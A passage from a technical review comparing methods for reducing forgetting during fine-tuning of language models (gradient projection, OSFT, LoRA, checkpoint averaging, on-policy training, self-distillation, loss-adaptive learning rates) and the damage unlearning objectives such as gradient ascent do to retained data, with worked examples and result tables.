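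A-GEM must compute a gradient on stored data at every step, so it needs about as much computation as replay. It also loses some of replay's benefit, because it blocks harmful steps but does not repair harm already done.

### What a first-order guarantee leaves out

When a model has just finished training on the old data, the gradient of the old loss is about zero, so A-GEM has nothing to project against. In the EWC example, the first step from (0, 0) therefore changes both weights equally, even though changing one does 100 times as much damage as changing the other. A-GEM can detect the conflict only after some damage has occurred. If its guarantee held exactly, the model could not learn at all, since any move away from (0, 0) raises the old loss. A-GEM can make progress there only because finite steps raise the old loss through its curvature. These increases can add up, as they may have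 done in the unlearning runs by Cai and colleagues.

The optimiser can undo the projection too. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is $(-0.8, 0.6)$ in the example above, the projected gradient is $(0.36, 0.48)$. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the full learning rate $\eta$, so the step is $-\eta(1, 1)$. This raises the old loss by $0.2\eta$, a quarter of the increase from a plain gradient step without projection.

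Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients of the model's outputs on old examples instead of gradients of the loss, because output gradients don't vanish when the model fits an example well. It then makes each new update orthogonal to all the stored gradients, which keeps the outputs on those examples fixed to first order.

Holding the outputs on some examples constant can damage the outputs on others. In the earlier linear model, the optimised example is $(1, 0)$ and the retained examples are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. Suppose the method has stored only $(0.6, 0.8)$. To raise the output on $(1, 0)$ by 1 without changing the output on the stored example, the weights have to change by $(1, -0.75)$. This lowers the output on $(0, 1)$ by 0.75, whereas plain training wouldn't have changed it. If the method stores both retained examples, any change to the weights would alter at least one of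 their outputs, so the model can't learn.

Storage is the other obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of one output takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a language model has an output for every vocabulary token at every position. Gradient projection memory saves space by storing the main directions of each layer's activity on old data, but Nayak and colleagues object that this memory still grows with every task.

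### Orthogonal subspaces in language models

Nayak and colleagues designed orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) to avoid storing gradients or directions of activity from old tasks. It infers the directions to protect from the weights, using singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the part of a layer's input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. OSFT trains only the terms with small $\sigma_i$, on the assumption that those with large $\sigma_i$ contain most of what the model has learned. The fraction of terms it protects in each layer depends on how similar the layer's outputs are to its inputs on examples from the preceding task, so OSFT still needs some old data when a new task begins. Layers with higher similarity get more protection, and a layer with average similarity keeps 80% of its terms fixed.

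Nayak and colleagues tested the assumption on Granite 8B. In one weight matrix, activity from an old task was concentrated in the top few directions, and removing 99% of the directions didn't lower benchmark performance. But removing 10% of the directions in the attention key matrices lowered the average benchmark score in nine of twelve tests. Training can also make a small component large, even if removing that component would be harmless.

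The method did well on the tasks it was trained on. After 15 tasks, T5-Large averaged 71.3% with the method and 69.6% with O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of weights and pushes these sets to be orthogonal. On TRACE, a varied sequence of eight tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.4% with the method, 41.3% with O-LoRA and 23.0% with plain fine-tuning. In a separate sequence of five tasks, halving the protected fraction cut average accuracy from 79.6% to 51.5%.

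Results were more mixed for abilities the model had before the sequence. After TRACE, its score on general knowledge rose from 46.6 to 47.7 and its score on reading in several languages rose from 23.5 to 35.8. Its score on school mathematics fell from 26.1 to 7.7, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method preserves general capabilities. One possible reason is that the researchers also used a schedule that protects a fraction $(i-1)/n$ of the terms during task $i$ of $n$. This schedule protects nothing during the first task, when the model still has all its original abilities. The 2026 version gives an average trainable share of about 56% on TRACE, which matches what this schedule produces over eight tasks.

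The projection is also weaker than it sounds. Let $U$ and $V$ contain the protected output and input directions. The published rule replaces a layer's gradient $G$ with

$$G - U U^\top G\, V V^\top$$

This rule removes only the part of the gradient that links a protected input direction to a protected output direction, so an old input along a protected direction can still produce a new output along an unprotected one. If a layer protects 80% of its directions on each side, the rule removes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the gradient's dimensions. A strict rule that touched no protected direction on either side would remove 96%. In 2026, Nayak and colleagues described an implementation closer to the strict rule. It trains only the unprotected components and uses a further projection to keep them at right angles to the protected ones.

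OSFT's memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but it is high from the start. According to Red Hat (2026), whose researchers led the method's development, OSFT stores the three factors of each weight matrix in addition to the matrix itself. This roughly triples the storage for a square matrix. At four bytes per number, a 7-billion-parameter model made up of square matrices would need about 84 gigabytes for its weights instead of 28, before counting gradients.

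### A comparison on four newer models

*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned the eight TRACE tasks in three orders, from 1,000 examples per task. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three orders, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not one of the eight tasks.

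| Method | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain full fine-tuning | 3.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 21.6% |
| EWC | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 21.5% |
| GEM | 2.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 20.1% |
| Replay of earlier tasks | 3.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 20.2% |
| OSFT | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| LoRA | 34.1% | 21.0% | 44.6% | 70.9% |

EWC, GEM and replay had information only about earlier tasks in the sequence, and none from pretraining, which may explain why they seem useless here. They did better on the tasks they were set up to protect. Llama's final average on the eight tasks was 29.7 with plain fine-tuning, 34.7 with EWC, 36.8 with GEM and 42.6 with replay, though the gains from EWC and GEM were smaller or absent in the other models. Wang and colleagues tried only one penalty strength for EWC.

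OSFT's result is more damaging because the method is meant to protect knowledge from pretraining. However, Wang and colleagues didn't replicate the method exactly. They measured layer importance on general text instead of on the preceding task, and they describe the weaker projection rule.

Some of the collapse may also be a change in how the models answer. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen scored 49.6% on GSM8K when two arithmetic tasks came at the start of the sequence, but 11.1% and 4.3% when they came near the end. The arithmetic tasks may have taught it to give a bare number without showing its working, a habit that later tasks could have weakened.

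### Low-rank updates and freezing

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), by far the most successful method in the table, the small addition to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is a scaled product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

$A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank $r$ of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The gradients and optimiser states shrink by the same factor, and developers use LoRA mainly to save memory.

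LoRA limits how many directions a layer's change can use, but not how large the change is or whether the directions are harmful. Even rank-1 adapters, which use a single direction, have produced emergent misalignment. Restricting the update can also rule out harmless solutions along with harmful ones, as the two-weight example from EWC shows. Freezing the first weight leads to the solution (0, 1), which raises the old loss by only 0.5. But if the two weights can change only by equal amounts, the only solution is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the old loss by 12.6, and adding a penalty or replay can't improve on it.

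Results for two LoRA variants suggest that the choice of directions matters in practice. PiSSA starts the trainable matrices from the largest singular components of $W$, and MiLoRA starts them from the smallest. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MiLoRA preserved more school mathematics ability than PiSSA in 10 of 12 comparisons, which supports the assumption behind OSFT. In one Llama run, when they extended the adapters from two matrices per layer to all of them, GSM8K accuracy fell from 39.4% to 3.6% with PiSSA but only from 45.5% to 41.6% with MiLoRA. However, MiLoRA isn't reliably better, since in one training order Gemma scored 5.5% with MiLoRA and 55.0% with PiSSA.

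Wang and colleagues' own method, SVC, chooses directions by estimating their cost. It splits each weight matrix into singular components and asks how much the layer's output on general text would change if training rotated a given component. If $\Delta W$ is the expected change in the weights, the cost is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. This is the size of the spillover within one layer. The method uses 30,000 passages of public web text and Python code to estimate it, and needs no labels. Training can then change the strength of every component but rotate only those that offer a good ratio of learning to cost.

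The most informative experiment varied which components of Llama could rotate, while keeping the training data and the number of components fixed. Rotating the components with the highest estimated harm gave 2.7% accuracy on GSM8K and an average of 29.3 on the eight tasks. Rotating those with the lowest gave 51.4% and 51.1, so the number of trainable directions can't explain the difference. The components with high estimated harm probably also moved further, because the estimate grows with the size of the gradient, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of distance. Selecting components on estimated harm alone did about as well as the full method, which scored 51.6% and 49.6, so the estimate of learning seems to add little.

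### Does LoRA forget less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA usually learned less but preserved more of the models' performance on other tasks.

Marek and colleagues found instead that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, even though it learned less, when they fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text. They conclude that we can't assume a method forgets less just because it learns less.

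That principle is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence about LoRA in general. It shows one run per method, all at a learning rate of 0.00001. That rate was chosen to keep forgetting low, and it may suit full fine-tuning much better than LoRA, which developers usually train at higher rates. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

In their experiments, LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning but learned about as much, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that it learned less. The reported averages imply that, immediately after training on each task, Llama scored an average of 45.2 with LoRA and 44.2 with full fine-tuning, and Qwen scored 52.6 and 53.1. With only 1,000 examples per task, a low-rank change may have been enough to learn everything in the data, which would be less likely with the much larger datasets that Biderman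 and colleagues used.

Together, the three studies suggest that LoRA often causes less forgetting but does not guarantee it. Even within the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy after LoRA training was 73.1%, 56.9% or 3.9%, depending only on the order of the tasks. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each method and compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for other methods.

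### Averaging with earlier checkpoints

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones is simpler still. In the two-weight example, it moves the plain solution from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25). This halves the progress on the new task, as the sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.5, but it cuts the increase in the old loss by three quarters, from 12.6 to 3.2. The old loss rises with the square of the distance from the original weights, so halving the distance quarters the increase.

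Kleiman and colleagues average repeatedly during fine-tuning. At regular intervals, they replace the current weights $\theta$ with

$$(1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

usually with $\beta = 0.5$, and then continue training. If they did this after every step with a small $\beta$, it would be equivalent to a uniform penalty. One gradient step with a uniform penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives

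$$\theta - \eta\big(\nabla L_{\text{new}} + \lambda(\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

which is an average with $\beta = \eta\lambda$ plus an ordinary gradient step. Averaging only occasionally is cheaper, since the old weights needn't be in memory at every step.

The experiment fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B first on mathematics and then on law. Before the law training, the model scored 38% on GSM8K and 19% on a case law test.

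| Law training | Distance from mathematics model | Mathematics | Case law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.0 | 0% | 76% |
| One average, at the end | 45.5 | 5% | 74% |
| Average every half of the run | 35.4 | 13% | 69% |
| Average every quarter | 24.2 | 31% | 67% |
| Average every tenth | 10.9 | 36% | 59% |
| 10% replay | 82.2 | 33% | 72% |

Frequent averaging preserved about as much mathematics as replay did and needed no stored examples, but the model did somewhat worse on case law. The loss on the second task was larger when that task was programming. Averaging every quarter of the run kept mathematics at 35%, but the model solved only 3.8% of the programming problems, compared with 13% after plain fine-tuning.

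Averaging preserved mathematics by keeping the weights close to where they started, as the distances in the table show. With replay, the weights moved 90% as far as in plain fine-tuning, but the model still kept most of its mathematics. It also learned more law than with any averaging schedule that preserved a similar amount of mathematics.

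## Choosing training targets close to what the model already does

Most questions have many acceptable answers, some much closer than others to what the model would have written anyway. Training on the closer answers can teach the same task while changing the model's other behaviour less. This may be why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

### Supervised and policy-gradient objectives

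Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \beta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $\beta$ is an outside source of answers, such as human writers or another model. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, minimise

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

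Here the model generates the answers itself. The advantage $A$ is positive for answers that get more reward than the model's other answers to the same prompt, and negative for those that get less. Each update treats the sampled answers as fixed and differentiates only $\ln \pi$. Researchers call data sampled from the current model on-policy and other data off-policy.

The earlier formula for the gap gives the target's entry in the gradient on the logits as −0.99 when the target has probability 0.01, but only −0.1 when it has probability 0.9. Tokens with low probability under the model are common in text by another writer and rare in the model's own samples. The gradient of $\ln \pi$ averages to exactly zero over the model's own samples, so on-policy training changes the model, on average, only where some answers receive higher rewards than others.

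Suppose a question has three correct answers, A, B and C, and one wrong one, D, and the reference answer is C.

| Answer | Original model | After supervised training on C | Closest distribution that is always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 0% | 66% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| C (correct) | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| D (wrong) | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The first supervised gradient has a length of 1.20, while the average policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, has a length of 0.10. Adam's rescaling would shrink that difference in step size, but the two gradients also point in different directions. The models at both end points of training always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model is 4.6 for the supervised end point and 0.09 for the one closest to the original.

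Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy-gradient method reaches the closest distribution, and call this preference for close solutions "RL's Razor". The method repeatedly samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fits the model to the rest. The proof assumes that each fit is nearly exact and that the model belongs to a simpler family than neural networks. Real gradient steps only approximate the idealised method. In the example, the first step raises A's logit twice as much as B's, so the model drifts towards A.

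### The experiments behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

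For each method, they trained models with many settings and drew the Pareto frontier, which is the best performance on old tasks achieved at each level of performance on the new task. As models improved on the new task, performance on old tasks hardly changed along the reinforcement-learning frontier but fell along the supervised one. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial losses on the old ones. Supervised chemistry training showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

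To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough to run hundreds of times per method. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones and measured forgetting on the clothing. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different labellings were fully correct. One supervised version labelled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, while another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5.

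These labellings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and new outputs on the digit task, the supervised and reinforcement-learning runs fell on one curve. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, KL divergence taken in the opposite order explained 93%, while the best measure of weight change explained 58% and changes in internal activity at most 55%.

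In the most convincing test, Shenfeld and colleagues used only supervised training. For each image, they considered the distributions that give only correct labels, calculated which was closest to the original network's probabilities, and drew training labels from it. A network trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did. At least in this small task, the choice of targets mattered more than the training algorithm.

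### The dispute over the cause

Unlike ordinary supervised training, policy-gradient methods also learn from wrong answers. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and attributed it to these negative examples. To test whether negative examples or on-policy data explained the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on a chemistry task. An on-policy method that trained only on the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO. An off-policy method that also learned from another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that on-policy data mattered more than negative examples, though only on one task.

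According to *Retaining by Doing*, Lai and colleagues hold a different view, that GRPO's way of calculating advantages protects old abilities. The paper's own experiments included REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while neither GRPO nor REINFORCE lowered it. But REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO. On Countdown, a number puzzle, REINFORCE gained 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4, so REINFORCE's low forgetting there is weak evidence about whether the advantage calculation matters.

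The paper's correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker evidence against the results from Shenfeld and colleagues than it looks, because it pools three tasks with very different scales. After supervised training, every divergence on Countdown was at least 13 times as large as any on the other two tasks. When calculated separately for each task from the same published figures, the correlation is 0.90 for Countdown, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.75 for instruction following.

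Each of these correlations rests on only six results, and much of the relationship comes from GRPO having both low divergence and low forgetting. Among the supervised runs, higher divergence sometimes goes with less forgetting. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge, training on its own answers produced a divergence of 39 and a 34.6-point drop, while training on a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48 and a 28.9-point drop. KL divergence therefore separates the two families of methods well but is less reliable for choosing between supervised datasets.

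That example also shows that answers written by the original model are not enough, because once training begins they no longer come from the current model. *Retaining by Doing* reports that when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training on the correct ones matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

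The paper explains the benefit with a simulation in which a probability distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had both peaks, an objective resembling reinforcement learning moved the new peak into place and left the old one almost intact, while a supervised objective took probability from the old peak. When the model had only one peak, the supervised objective caused slightly less forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) criticises a comparison of this kind because the supervised objective fits only new data, while the other fits a mixture that includes old behaviour, which is something like built-in replay. The simulation therefore can't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

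### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the view that off-policy training necessarily causes forgetting. They reran four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, then repeated the supervised training with learning rates 5 to 10 times lower and batches 4 to 8 times smaller. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

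| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

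Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every case but matched GRPO in only one, and GRPO still had clearly better retention on the smaller model.

*Retaining by Doing* had also tested a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little, even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, because smaller batches give a model more updates per pass, and so more chances to learn when each update is small. Two passes with batches of 16 take as many steps as sixteen passes with batches of 128.

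These results are compatible with RL's Razor. The language-model experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues included a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, the same settings that worked for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, and supervised training still had the worse frontier. Gentler training may also forget less because it ends closer to the original model, as the KL explanation would predict. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs of forgetting that could be measured without testing old abilities, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished severe forgetting from mild. They did not test KL divergence on the new task as a warning sign.

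Their main practical advice is to choose training settings by both new-task accuracy and how well the model keeps its old abilities. On chemistry, choosing by new-task accuracy alone raised that accuracy by another 2.2 points for supervised training but lowered scores on old abilities by 7.1 points. Testing every old ability for every setting takes a lot of compute, but in their experiments three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, led to the same choices as the full set of nine.

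### On-policy self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a 2026 method by Shenfeld and others, turns these examples into on-policy training. The model acts as its own teacher by reading the example answer $y^*$ before the student, which sees only the question, writes an answer $\hat y$. Training then minimises

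$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with supervised training on Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the settings for each method by the sum of learning and retention. On chemistry, supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The methods were also close on tool use. SDFT was clearly better on bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it took about 1.9 times as much compute because the student model has to generate answers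 during training.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which gives the teacher feedback or a correct solution. The paper reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on programming. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when a model learned mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO learned the first two faster, reaching 65.7% on science compared with 56.4% for GRPO. But by the end of the sequence, its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, down from the original model's 48.9%, while GRPO finished above the original in every category. A version of SDPO with a faster-changing teacher collapsed to near zero after the third task.

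SDPO samples on-policy, but its targets can still be far from the original model's behaviour. In the four-answer example, a teacher that has read answer C will favour C, even though A and B are equally correct. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's preferred distribution is at least as far from the original model, in KL divergence, as the closest distribution with the same success rate. This is true of any distribution with that success rate, including whatever GRPO produces, so the proof doesn't establish which method drifts further. In their measurements, however, SDPO changed both the weights and the responses more than GRPO did.

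### Favouring easy examples

Supervised training can also stay closer to the original model by giving less weight to examples that model finds unlikely. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss under the original model and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. An example at the median has a weight of 0.37, one with half the median loss has 0.61, and one with three times the median has 0.05. The formula is a compromise between putting all the weight on the easiest example and spreading it evenly. The weights stay fixed throughout training, and the method needs no old data.

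Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-18, on six new datasets. Its accuracy on the original images fell from 69.8% to 19.6% with ordinary training, but only to 65.2% when the training examples were weighted. Weighting also reduced average accuracy on the new datasets, from 89.1% to 83.9%. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, weighting preserved 5.4 points more accuracy on old tasks than ordinary training did, but lowered the score on a mathematics test by 0.8 points.

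The example weights protect old abilities partly by preventing some new learning. Sanyal and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the weights almost stop training in one direction. This helps when difficult examples are noisy or unnecessary, but it is a problem when they contain the new knowledge.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, keep the difficult examples at full weight but take smaller steps when the loss is high. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and batch loss $L$ raises the old loss by at most

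$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The gap between the model's probabilities and the targets is at most proportional to $\sqrt L$, and the gap limits the size of the gradient, which in turn limits how far one step can change old outputs. Their method, FINCH, keeps the first term constant by setting

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant chosen by the developer. In practice, the method uses a moving average of recent losses and caps the learning rate. A loss of 4 gives half the rate of a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the rate. The model therefore starts slowly and speeds up as it learns.

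The bound only roughly predicts actual damage. Lowering a target's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raises $\sqrt L$ by 73%, but the target's entry in the gradient grows by only 11%, from 0.9 to 0.999. The proof also doesn't cover AdamW, which the experiments used.

The results are nevertheless strong. The table shows Qwen3-4B after training on facts about invented authors, with forgetting measured on four general benchmarks.

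| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Supervised training, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Easy-example weighting | 77.5% | −8.0 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Across three kinds of task and two models, the models lost a total of 61.9 points on the old benchmarks with ordinary training and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. After training on invented facts, FINCH cut the loss on a truthfulness test from 13.9 points to 2.6. The model's stated confidence still became less accurate, but less so than with ordinary training.

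These comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage, because Prashant and colleagues chose each competing method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. But a small constant learning rate did much worse here than in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues, perhaps because learning invented facts requires larger changes to the model than learning tasks it can already partly do.

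### Knowledge the model cannot sample

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled a group of 64 answers for each prompt. If a model answers correctly once in a thousand tries, only 6% of groups that size contain a correct answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For an invented author's birthplace, the chance of a correct answer may be so low that reinforcement learning never begins. The proof of RL's Razor assumes that the model has some chance of success, which excludes this case.

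Self-distillation partly avoids the problem. The teacher is given the right answer, so it can raise the probability of a token that the student would never sample. But the student must first generate a passage where that token belongs, and Prashant and colleagues note that such methods work poorly when the model gives the relevant text a low probability.

On-policy training can also cause severe forgetting when the model does learn. *CFA* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text. Learning navigation lowered the score on its worst-affected old benchmark by only 1 or 2 points, but learning puzzles or questions from medical books lowered it by 25 to 39. The model began with about 27.5% accuracy on both navigation and puzzles, but the paper suggests that forgetting differed because of how much of that accuracy was real ability and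 how much was lucky guessing.

Teaching a model a new fact also requires a minimum KL divergence from the original model. Raising the fact's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9 produces a divergence of at least 8.0 on that question, whichever method the developer uses, compared with 0.09 in the four-answer example. The model's outputs on other data need not change as much. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the divergence on the old task's data. According to its analysis, keeping outputs stable on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. When they are not, a KL penalty on retained data is a more direct safeguard.

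## Unlearning objectives and the damage they do to retained data

Unlearning is meant to remove what a model learned from the forget set and keep what it learned from the retain set. Most methods for language models use further gradient steps, so they can damage retained abilities as fine-tuning does.

### The retraining standard

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual goal of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. The reference for that behaviour is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs too much, so developers look for cheaper ways to get the same behaviour, and researchers retrain only when the experiment is small enough.

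A model retrained without the forget set would still do well on parts of it. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of removing the Harry Potter books. A model that had never been trained on them might still predict much of a sentence about a character who makes some telephone calls and shouts, because it had learned from other novels. The target loss for each forgotten example is therefore the retrained model's loss, which the developer doesn't know. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Different examples also reach their targets at different times during a run, so no single stopping time suits them all.

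Removing a dangerous ability is a different goal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers often use this benchmark with Zephyr-7B, which was never separately trained on the forget data. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the model's hazardous knowledge comes from its general training, including pretraining. Nobody can list every passage that contributed, so in practice there is no model retrained without those passages to compare with. Even such a model might not be safe, because it could have worked out the same facts from other texts. Success here means low scores on the dangerous questions and unchanged scores on everything else.

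### Gradient ascent

The simplest method takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and raises it. This is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget}}\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $y$. The idea is to reverse the training that made these answers probable.

This objective has no minimum, because $\ln \pi$ falls without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero. By the earlier formula for the gap between prediction and target, an ascent step lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi$. The steps therefore grow as the token becomes less likely and then stay nearly constant, whereas in ordinary training they shrink as the predictions improve. A token whose probability is already one in a million still gets almost the largest possible push, and every push also changes the outputs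 on retained data.

Zhang and colleagues observed what they call catastrophic collapse on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest at its sixth step to a model retrained without their data. After that, both forgetting and general performance got much worse, and the model began to write gibberish. Gibberish counts against forgetting too, because a retrained model would give fluent but wrong answers.

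### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds the retained data to the objective:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \rho\, L_{\text{forget}}$$

Setting $\rho$ to zero gives ordinary training on the retain set, as in retraining. Any positive $\rho$ adds a push that retraining doesn't have.

Zhao and colleagues calculated where this push leads in a linear model with squared loss. If $e_f^-$ is the list of the retrained model's errors on the forget set, then the outputs on any inputs $X_a$ differ from the retrained model's by

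$$\frac{\rho}{n}\, K_{af}\Big(I - \frac{\rho}{n} K_{ff}\Big)^{-1} e_f^-$$

$K_{ff}$ is the forget self-leverage from the earlier retraining formula, and $K_{af}$ is the retain cross-leverage when $X_a$ is the retain set. Self-leverage amplifies the push, and cross-leverage transfers it to the retained outputs.

The earlier linear example shows how quickly the amplification can grow. Joint training used one copy of (1, 0) with a target of 1, and ten copies each of (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) with targets of 0. The trained model's output was 0.31 on (1, 0) and 0.11 on (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the developer now wants to unlearn (1, 0), and both losses are sums over examples.

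| Model | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Retrained (ρ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| ρ = 1 | −0.84 | −0.31 |
| ρ = 2 | −10.25 | −3.75 |
| ρ = 2.2 | no minimum | no minimum |

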